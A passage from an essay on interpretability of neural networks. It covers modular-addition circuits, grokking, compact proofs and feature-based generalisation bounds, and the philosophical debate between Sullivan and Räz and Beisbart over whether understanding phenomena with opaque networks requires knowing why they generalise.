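An algorithm that predicts a network's answers might not be the one the network uses, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the algorithm's parts in the weights and the values passing through the network. They could describe almost everything the weights at the output end do with ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Of the 512 nodes, 433 mostly followed a simple formula based on a single frequency.

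They also ran ablations, removing or replacing part of a network to see how its performance changes. The loss in the table is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 nodes' values with the formula | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten patterns when reading the nodes | 0.00000012 |
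| Remove only the ten patterns | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten patterns the network did worse than guessing. With only those patterns, it did slightly better than before. The rest of what the nodes compute is therefore mostly noise when it comes to addition. These results are much stronger evidence than a correlation between some property of networks and their generalisation gaps, because the researchers intervened on the mechanism itself.

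Nanda and colleagues showed that the nodes' values contain the cosine and sine of w(a + b), but as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, they did not explain how the ReLU nodes produce them in step 2. That step requires multiplying two values, which a single ReLU node cannot do. A list of what the nodes do for all 12,769 pairs would be no shorter than the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

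### The delayed jump in test accuracy

The adding network first memorised its training pairs, soon reaching 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to find out what happened during the delay. At each stage they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how much worse it did on its training pairs without them.

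| Passes through the data | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It came to rely more and more on the five frequencies, but test loss hardly changed |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded, and test loss fell suddenly |

The jump came after the network had developed the circular algorithm. Until then, what remained of the memorised answers had interfered with its predictions for new pairs. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, the penalty on large weights, because the circular algorithm can fit the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation needs. With less weight decay the delay was much longer, and without any regularisation the networks did not grok at all. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together.

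Regularisation mattered much more here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on photographs, so no general claim that regularisation does or does not explain generalisation would be right about both cases.

Grokking also supports Kawaguchi and colleagues' argument. The network has the same architecture, training pairs and labels after 5,000 passes as after 14,000, and it fits those pairs perfectly both times, but only the later version generalises well. Neither the capacity of the class nor the structure of the data can explain the difference. The total size of the weights does fall sharply during the last phase, but that doesn't show that the network is adding angles.

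Explaining the finished algorithm is easier than explaining why training produced it. Similar transformers can also learn a variant of the circular method, which researchers call the "Pizza" algorithm, as distinct from the original "Clock". *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) calls it an open problem to explain how training leads to such algorithms in as much detail as the algorithms themselves. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would occur.

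### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers can disagree about a mechanism even when the network is tiny and they have all its weights. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the work on addition to other operations, such as following one shuffle of five objects with another. It proposed a general algorithm that includes the circular one as a special case. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated the experiments for shuffles of five and six objects and came to different conclusions about what the networks do. Settling such disputes requires a test that is harder to pass than an ablation.

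Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed that people who understand how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible sequences.

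The network gives more attention to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 42 and 40, for example, 42 gets almost 12 times as much attention as 40. The network then copies the number that gets the most attention.

The longest proof runs the network on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy but uses nothing about how the network works inside. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention averages the contributions of different numbers. If the network is right about 42, 5, 5, 10 and 42, 9, 9, 10, and about the other simple sequences made from the same numbers, it must also be right about 42, 5, 9, 10. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs also use the rule that attention depends on a number's size, which lets them treat all sufficiently small numbers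 together.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Check at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs consistently gave weaker guarantees, because a proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. For instance, the attention rule is only approximately true, so the proof must allow for the most damaging error consistent with the approximation. The last two rows differ in how they take the worst case. The cruder version can assume one input for one part of the network and a different input for another, although both parts always receive the same input.

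Such a proof covers every sequence, including those the network never saw in training. Unlike a generalisation bound, it needs no random sample and has no probability of failure. But it requires an exact definition of the right answer, which is available for finding the largest of four numbers but not for predicting which patients will develop diabetes.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism. A tight bound indicates that the explanation is accurate, and a short proof indicates that it is simple. There is some evidence that this grading works, since among proofs of the same length, those for networks that followed the attention rule more closely tended to give better guarantees. In the clearest case, though, this accounted for only about 41% of the variation.

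*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then applied the test to the dispute about shuffles by turning both its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs. The new explanation gave useful guarantees for a large share of the networks, and those for which it failed often did not fit the explanation. The earlier explanations had seemed well supported but had missed some of the networks' structure.

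Gross and colleagues worked out the mechanism by studying one network with ordinary methods, then used the proofs to check their explanation. They concede that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They see the build-up of unexplained errors as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger networks. When they approximated several sets of weights separately, the worst-case error for the combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't accumulate in practice.

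*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) addresses another obstacle, the need for people to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a second network that learns a single list of features from which it approximately reconstructs the values in many layers of the original. The paper describes how to turn a crosscoder into a proof automatically by bounding the reconstruction error one layer at a time. If every layer can double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound on the error after ten layers is about 10, which is far too large to be useful.

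The errors were too large to give a non-vacuous bound for a whole model, even though the main experiments used a language model with only 33 million weights. Bounds for individual layers were more informative. The errors were large partly because several features affect the same node at once. With only the strongest feature kept at each node in one layer, training the crosscoder to reduce this overlap raised performance from 10% to 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved. However, the paper says the method is not yet practical for large models.

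### Counting a language model's features

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, took a less demanding route to a bound based on features. They used a sparse autoencoder, which works like a crosscoder for a single layer and describes the layer's values with a few features from a long list. Their bound depends on how many features the model uses across a large collection of text, instead of on how many weights it has. If the list has m features and the model uses P of them, the bound on its loss includes this penalty:

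penalty = B × √( P × ln(em/P) / 2N )

Here N is the number of text samples, e is about 2.718 and B is the largest possible loss, about 16.6 bits for GPT-2 Small. The loss is −log₂ p, measured in bits. Mixing the models' predictions with random guesses in equal parts limits the loss and adds at most one bit to it.

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from random guessing | 15.62 bits | 17.97 bits |
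| Upper bound on the model's loss | 14.84 bits | 13.60 bits |
| Measured loss, using the features | 7.37 bits | 6.43 bits |
| Features counted as in use | 24,399 of 24,576 | 16,001 of 16,384 |

Both bounds are non-vacuous, but they guarantee very little. A loss of 14.84 bits corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 29,000 for the correct token, compared with 1 in 50,000 for random guessing and about 1 in 165 for the measured loss. GPT-2 Small's bound is also sensitive to the number of text samples used to identify the features. It rose to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing, when the researchers used about 1,000 samples instead of 6,250.

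The bound doesn't support the claim that the models generalise because they use few features, since both used nearly all the features on the list. The penalty is also an overestimate in this case. It comes from counting the ways to choose P features out of m, but choosing 24,399 out of 24,576 is the same as leaving out 177, and there are far fewer ways to do that than the formula gives. An exact count would reduce GPT-2 Small's penalty from about 7 bits to 1.4. A model that used every feature would have almost no penalty, so the exact version would not reward using few features.

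More fundamentally, both the language model and the autoencoder are fully trained before the evaluation begins, so the samples serve as a test set. Hoeffding's inequality, applied directly to a model's loss on the same 70,000 samples, would give a bound less than 0.1 bits above the measured loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that this bound would be tighter than theirs, but defend theirs as an explanation of why the model generalises. To support that claim, they would need to show that the features add something to the guarantee beyond what the test samples already provide.

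### How far this reaches for large models

Nobody has explained a current large language model's success as Nanda and colleagues explained the adding network's. Their explanation took a great deal of manual work, even though the network had only one layer and performed one task with a known answer. A large language model has many more layers and performs many tasks with no agreed algorithm to look for.

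Ladner and Althoff reported in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) that methods for tracing the active parts of the original network do not yet scale to the most advanced models. Researchers usually study a stand-in instead, replacing some of the network's computations with an autoencoder or a similar tool whose features are easier to interpret. An explanation of the stand-in applies to the model only if the two compute nearly the same thing. Ladner and Althoff found that the match got worse in later layers of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, arguably to the point where the features no longer allow a meaningful interpretation.

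Narrower questions are easier to answer. For example, changing the asthma entry in a patient's record works as a test on networks of any size, but it can reveal only a cue that somebody already suspects. The complete account of the adding network can also rule out cues that nobody had thought of, because the ablations show that almost nothing outside that account contributes to the network's answers.

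## Does understanding with a network require knowing why it generalises?

A doctor who uses a network to study a disease wants to learn about the disease, not the network. Sullivan argues that the doctor can do this even if nobody learns more about how such networks work. Räz and Beisbart disagree, partly because they have a more demanding idea of understanding.

### Kinds of explanation and understanding

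A how-possibly explanation describes something that could have produced an outcome, while a how-actually explanation describes what did produce it. For example, researchers have built computer simulations that reproduce known facts about the history of the Anasazi, an ancient people of the American Southwest. Räz and Beisbart point out that such a simulation doesn't explain the history if the real people didn't behave like the simulated ones. It then gives at most a how-possibly explanation. Doctors in the pneumonia project had a how-actually explanation of the low death rate among asthmatics, because they knew that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care.

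Someone who can give that explanation has explanatory understanding of the death rate. Objectual understanding is broader, and means knowing about a subject and grasping the connections within it, even if these are only logical or statistical. A zoologist who knows that whales are mammals can infer that they breathe air and suckle their young, even if she can't explain how whales came to have these traits.

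Sullivan doesn't commit to one theory of understanding, but she ties understanding closely to explanation, so Räz and Beisbart take her claim to be about explanatory understanding.

### Räz and Beisbart's argument

In their 2022 reply, Räz and Beisbart divide Sullivan's position into two theses:

- Positive Thesis: to understand phenomena with machine-learning models, scientists need models that are suitably linked to those phenomena.
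- Negative Thesis: to understand phenomena with these models, scientists do not need to understand how the models work better than they do now.

They leave the Positive Thesis alone. Their case against the Negative Thesis has four premises:

1. Understanding why something happens requires something close to a how-actually explanation.
2. A network can provide one only if it predicts well for the right reasons, using features that also explain the phenomenon.
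3. Scientists cannot tell whether it does this unless they know why it generalises.
4. Nobody knows this well enough at present.

Sullivan's factorial example suggests that scientists can ignore how a network works if they know what it computes. Räz and Beisbart reply that nobody knows what a network computes in the way that everyone knows what a factorial is. For the network that reads handwritten digits, researchers know the values of the correct labelling function only on the 70,000 images in the training and test sets. The trained network computes a different function, which is so complex that researchers sometimes cannot predict how its output will change when an image changes slightly.

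Schelling's model of segregation is a closer comparison, since nobody can predict the path of each coin. But Schelling chose the rule the coins follow, and it represents the simple idea that people move when they are in a small minority. Scientists can reason about what such a rule will do. The corresponding rules in a network come from training and involve too many weights to summarise.

In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to the philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, Sullivan separates a program's goal from how the program reaches it. A program that draws a subway map has to get the connections between stations right, but it can compute them in many ways. She says that scientists must know the goal, but that the method is often irrelevant. The factorial comparison still fails despite this distinction, because a programmer can prove that a routine always returns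 the right answer, which the definition of a factorial fixes for every number. The goal "predict schizophrenia" doesn't fix the right output for a new patient, so modellers have to test how often a network predicts correctly.

### What saliency maps can show

Sullivan also relies on saliency maps, which highlight parts of an image. A program typically finds those parts by calculating the gradient, which is how quickly a category's score changes with small changes in each pixel's brightness.

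Suppose a network's score for a disease is a × b, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The gradient is b for the first pixel and a for the second. If both pixels are black, both gradients are zero, so the map marks neither as important. Yet turning both white would raise the score from 0 to 1, and the map for that new image would mark both.

A map therefore describes how a network responds to small changes in one image. Räz and Beisbart argue that working out how a network behaves in general could take a huge number of maps, because maps may differ even for images that look alike. They also cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, who proposed that a map should change when someone scrambles the network's weights or its training labels. Some widely used methods failed these tests, so their maps could look convincing while revealing little about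 the network.

Saliency maps can still expose mistakes. In one of Sullivan's examples, a network told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and a map that highlights the snow is good evidence of that problem. She concedes the maps are only approximate, but thinks different kinds of saliency testing give modellers enough high-level knowledge to make understanding possible. Räz and Beisbart are right to be more cautious, because a few maps that highlight the animal are weak evidence that the network doesn't rely on other irrelevant features.

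### From accurate predictions to explanations

Räz and Beisbart find three achievements in Sullivan's examples, namely accurate predictions, how-possibly explanations and leads for further research. They accept that all three help, but deny that they together provide much explanatory understanding.

A model can accurately predict that a patient will develop diabetes without explaining why. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) likewise calls prediction necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. A network could give researchers a useful lead without even predicting well. Deep Patient could be said to offer a how-possibly explanation, since it shows that one model can predict many diseases from medical records. Räz and Beisbart object that this answers a question about modelling and does not describe a possible cause of any disease. The objection is fair, although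 Sullivan adds that the network also points to correlations that researchers could investigate.

They concede that networks can provide some objectual understanding, for instance by revealing such correlations. They find the Negative Thesis much more plausible if it is only about this kind of understanding.

Räz and Beisbart think that accurate prediction is not enough for explanatory understanding, because a network can predict well for the wrong reasons. Networks trained in the 1990s to predict deaths from pneumonia were accurate, but had probably learned to link asthma with a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma died less often because hospitals treated them more intensively. Anyone who treated the link as an explanation would have concluded that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. Räz and Beisbart hope that theorems about worst-case performance could help to exclude such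 networks, but ordinary generalisation bounds do not cover a change in how hospitals treat patients.

They hold that even an accurate network explains little unless scientists know how it reproduces the phenomenon and where it stops being accurate. This differs from the claim that a more accurate network would provide more understanding, which Sullivan could accept.

The weakest step in the argument is from knowing what a network relies on to knowing why it generalises. An engineer could find out whether a network relies on a scanner mark by erasing the mark from some images, without using any theory, and a general theory might not settle the question. Räz and Beisbart acknowledge that someone could understand one network's success without a general theory, but they expect there to be a general reason because so many networks succeed. Their premise about what scientists can tell is therefore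 plausible if it concerns the particular network, but not if it requires a general theory of generalisation.

### Evidence about the disease

Sullivan's main defence is that evidence about the disease, not a theory of the network, makes understanding possible. She tries to show this by comparing Deep Patient with the networks for melanoma and sexual orientation, which she considers equally opaque.

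Räz and Beisbart reply that the comparison supports only the Positive Thesis. They have a point, because a comparison in which opacity stays the same can't show whether opacity matters. If three plants get the same amount of water but different amounts of light, differences in their growth may show that light matters, but they can't show that water is irrelevant.

Other cases support Sullivan's view better. Suppose a network leads researchers to suspect that a certain infection causes a disease, and clinical trials then show that preventing the infection prevents the disease. The researchers have good evidence of a cause, whether or not anyone knows why the network predicted well. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, go further and say that the hypothesis need not correspond to anything in the model, as long as later research confirms it.

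But in that case the trials seem to provide the explanation, and the network only the idea. Sullivan anticipates this worry and argues that a model can still explain after researchers have established its link to the world, as Schelling's model can for cities where people have the preferences he assumed. Even if models do turn out to be temporary tools, she says, people still wouldn't need to understand them better to understand the phenomenon.

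Sullivan's reply to Tamir and Shech develops this view of models as tools. Tamir and Shech suggest that people can use a machine-learning model to understand how the features in its data are related, but should not expect it to explain the causes. Sullivan objects that scientists use such relationships to understand something else. On her view, a model prompts an explanation, which scientists have to combine with evidence from outside the model. Räz and Beisbart could accept nearly all of this, since they agree that networks are useful in research. But they would call the network a source of ideas, whereas she says that scientists gain understanding with it.

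### Spurious cues and link uncertainty

Another reply is that a spurious cue is a case of link uncertainty, because the problem lies in how the network's features relate to the world. If so, the pneumonia example supports Sullivan. Räz and Beisbart answer that knowing which features a network uses, and how it combines them for any input, is knowledge of the network itself. They conclude that link uncertainty cannot be neatly separated from understanding of the model. They say that removing link uncertainty will typically improve understanding of the model, and that understanding the model better can reduce link uncertainty.

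In the two-hospital example, the network fails at the second hospital because it reads the scanner mark and the mark there has nothing to do with the diagnosis. An engineer can discover what the network reads by erasing marks, without knowing anything about the second hospital, and a doctor there can discover how staff use the scanner without seeing the network. Predicting the failure requires knowing both what the network reads and how the second hospital uses the scanner.

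Conversely, removing link uncertainty improves understanding of the model only to a limited extent. Testing the network on patients from the second hospital would show that the link is bad, but not that the network uses the mark. If a network did equally well at both hospitals, that would be evidence that it doesn't rely mainly on anything that differs between them, but it would show little about how the network works.

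Sullivan comes close to accepting this overlap. She tells Tamir and Shech that no feature of a model is relevant or irrelevant in itself, because relevance depends on what people want to understand. The colours of a subway map and the programming language usually don't matter, but she says the importance a network gives to different features matters more for reducing link uncertainty. She still considers opacity largely an external problem, which scientists should address by checking a model against evidence and other models.

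Sullivan's treatment of the pneumonia case shows the limits of this approach. Tamir and Shech distinguish uncertainty about whether a model has an empirical connection to its target from uncertainty about whether the data and model represent the right target. The link between asthma and survival was real. According to Sullivan, the problem was that the model represented the risk of death under existing treatment plans, while the researchers also wanted to use it to plan treatment. She is right that this is a mismatch between the model and its target. But the researchers needed knowledge of a model as well as of the hospitals to recognise the mismatch. They noticed it because another model contained a readable rule about asthma, and they understood the rule because they knew how hospitals treated asthmatics.

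This overlap does not refute the Negative Thesis, which is only that scientists can manage with their present knowledge of networks. The thesis holds where tests for suspected cues and outside evidence are enough to establish the link, but it is harder to defend where the network may rely on a cue that nobody suspects.

### Trust without understanding

Some philosophers argue that scientists can be justified in believing an opaque model's results without understanding the model. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed this view, called computational reliabilism, for computer simulations. Many simulations have too many steps for a human to check them all. Durán and Formanek say that researchers may still believe the results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Alvin Goldman.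 If a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine may just be luck.

They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation: verification checks that the program correctly solves its equations, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis: researchers check whether quite different models give the same result.
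- The history of the method's successes and failures.
- Expert knowledge, which is usually weak evidence by itself.

Researchers also need reasons to trust these sources. For example, a simulation of Schelling's model is unreliable if the program does not scatter the pieces randomly at the start.

*Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (Durán 2023) extends the view to machine learning. The view fits neural networks imperfectly because their weights do not implement equations that scientists wrote down beforehand, which leaves less to verify. Scientists must therefore rely more on validation, and a fresh test set works well for validating predictions on data from the same source as the training data.

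Grote and colleagues have a more basic worry. A method's track record and expert judgement are good evidence only where a field has settled standards for using the model, and machine learning often disrupts those standards. For example, people still dispute how much weight judges should give to an algorithm's estimate of risk. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose what it should provide, which is a clear idea of how far to trust these models. The paper also reports a philosophical argument that predictive accuracy is not enough for knowledge, because the model must also use the right features and predict correctly if circumstances change. The network that reads the scanner mark fails this test even at the first hospital, where it is nearly always right.

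Reliabilism strengthens the case for using opaque networks to make predictions, but it doesn't settle the dispute about explanation, because people can trust a reliable process without knowing why it works.

### Whether a network contains an explanation

In *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), Beisbart returned to the question with a more conciliatory argument. He draws on several theories of understanding to list what someone needs in order to understand why something happened:

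- an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the event, meets some further condition such as naming a cause or a law, and contains nothing irrelevant
- the correctness of that explanation, at least in its central respects
- acceptance of the explanation
- the ability to reason with it, for instance about what would have happened if conditions had been slightly different
- a justification for accepting it.

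One of Beisbart's examples is a set of 32 networks that predicted the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their builders used almost no meteorology. If such a network correctly predicts a thunderstorm from earlier measurements, its calculation might contain an explanation of the storm. But scientists usually can't tell whether it does, and they can't accept or reason with an explanation they haven't identified. They can still use the network in a larger investigation to infer information that helps explain the weather. Beisbart thinks this use is what the more optimistic philosophers have in mind.

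This is a better argument than the one from generalisation. The obstacle here is that we do not know what a particular network's calculation contains, and progress in learning theory would not necessarily tell us.

Beisbart excludes networks whose architecture engineers have adapted to a specific problem. Such networks may be easier to interpret as models of the world. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) proposes that building a scientific theory into the architecture can help a network represent its target. For example, engineers can design a network so that rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces in the same way. Scientists then know one physically meaningful fact about the network before training starts, although they may know little about the rest of its calculation. Beisbart also sets aside whether networks themselves understand anything. Freeborn (2026)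 argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that they often do, but in a "fractured" way.

### If generalisation were fully explained

Räz and Beisbart's premise that nobody knows well enough why networks generalise rests on the random-label experiment and on 2021 surveys of the theory. Newer assessments are only slightly more optimistic. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls learning bounds loose but says they help explain why networks often generalise better with more training data. The premise is therefore still true if it means that nobody can fully explain why networks generalise, but some partial explanations exist.

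Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, offers a partial explanation based on the philosopher Wesley Salmon's account of statistical explanation. For Salmon, we explain an outcome by dividing cases into groups until no further information changes the probability within any group. For example, if a disease affects 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, and nothing else changes these figures, the division is complete. Räz proves that such divisions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics, which are the most compressed summaries of data that keep everything relevant to a given question. He connects this result to a theory in which networks learn to compress their inputs while keeping what is relevant to the labels.

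Räz calls this kind of explanation "subcausal". A summary of the images from the first hospital would have to keep the scanner mark, because the mark is highly relevant to the diagnosis there. A subcausal explanation could therefore account for a network's success without showing that the network had found a cause of disease.

Suppose theorists went much further and fully explained why networks of every common kind generalise. Most of Räz and Beisbart's premises would not change:

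| Premise | After a complete general theory |
|---|---|
| Understanding why requires something close to a how-actually explanation | Unchanged, because it is about understanding |
| The network must predict well for the right reasons | Unchanged, because accurate networks could still rely on spurious cues |
| Scientists cannot tell whether it does without knowing why it generalises | Still plausible only if it concerns the particular network |
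| Nobody knows this well enough | False of networks in general, but possibly true of a particular one |

Even full knowledge of one network might not give scientists an explanation they could use. Batterman and Woodward allow that the correlations networks use may be too complex to translate into categories people recognise. Scientists could then know why the network generalises and still be unable to use what it had learned to reason about the disease.

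Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a gap would remain even with a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly accurate explanation of how it works. A reliable model's predictions match what happens, and an accurate explanation matches the model, but the model could still work differently from the phenomenon.

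Suppose researchers train the network that adds numbers on a circle using the answers of a sealed calculator, which adds two numbers in the ordinary way and subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more. They could learn exactly how the network uses angles and why it gets every sum right. But if they inferred that the calculator also uses angles, they would be wrong, and studying the network further would not reveal the mistake. They would have to open the calculator or find other evidence about how it works.

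This supports the Positive Thesis, because the missing evidence has to come from outside the network. It does not support the Negative Thesis, since Räz and Beisbart claim only that knowledge of the network is necessary, not sufficient. Oh and Jin add that even a how-possibly explanation needs some outside support, such as an established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon. Without it, scientists cannot tell a feature that might cause the disease from one that merely helps predict it in their data.
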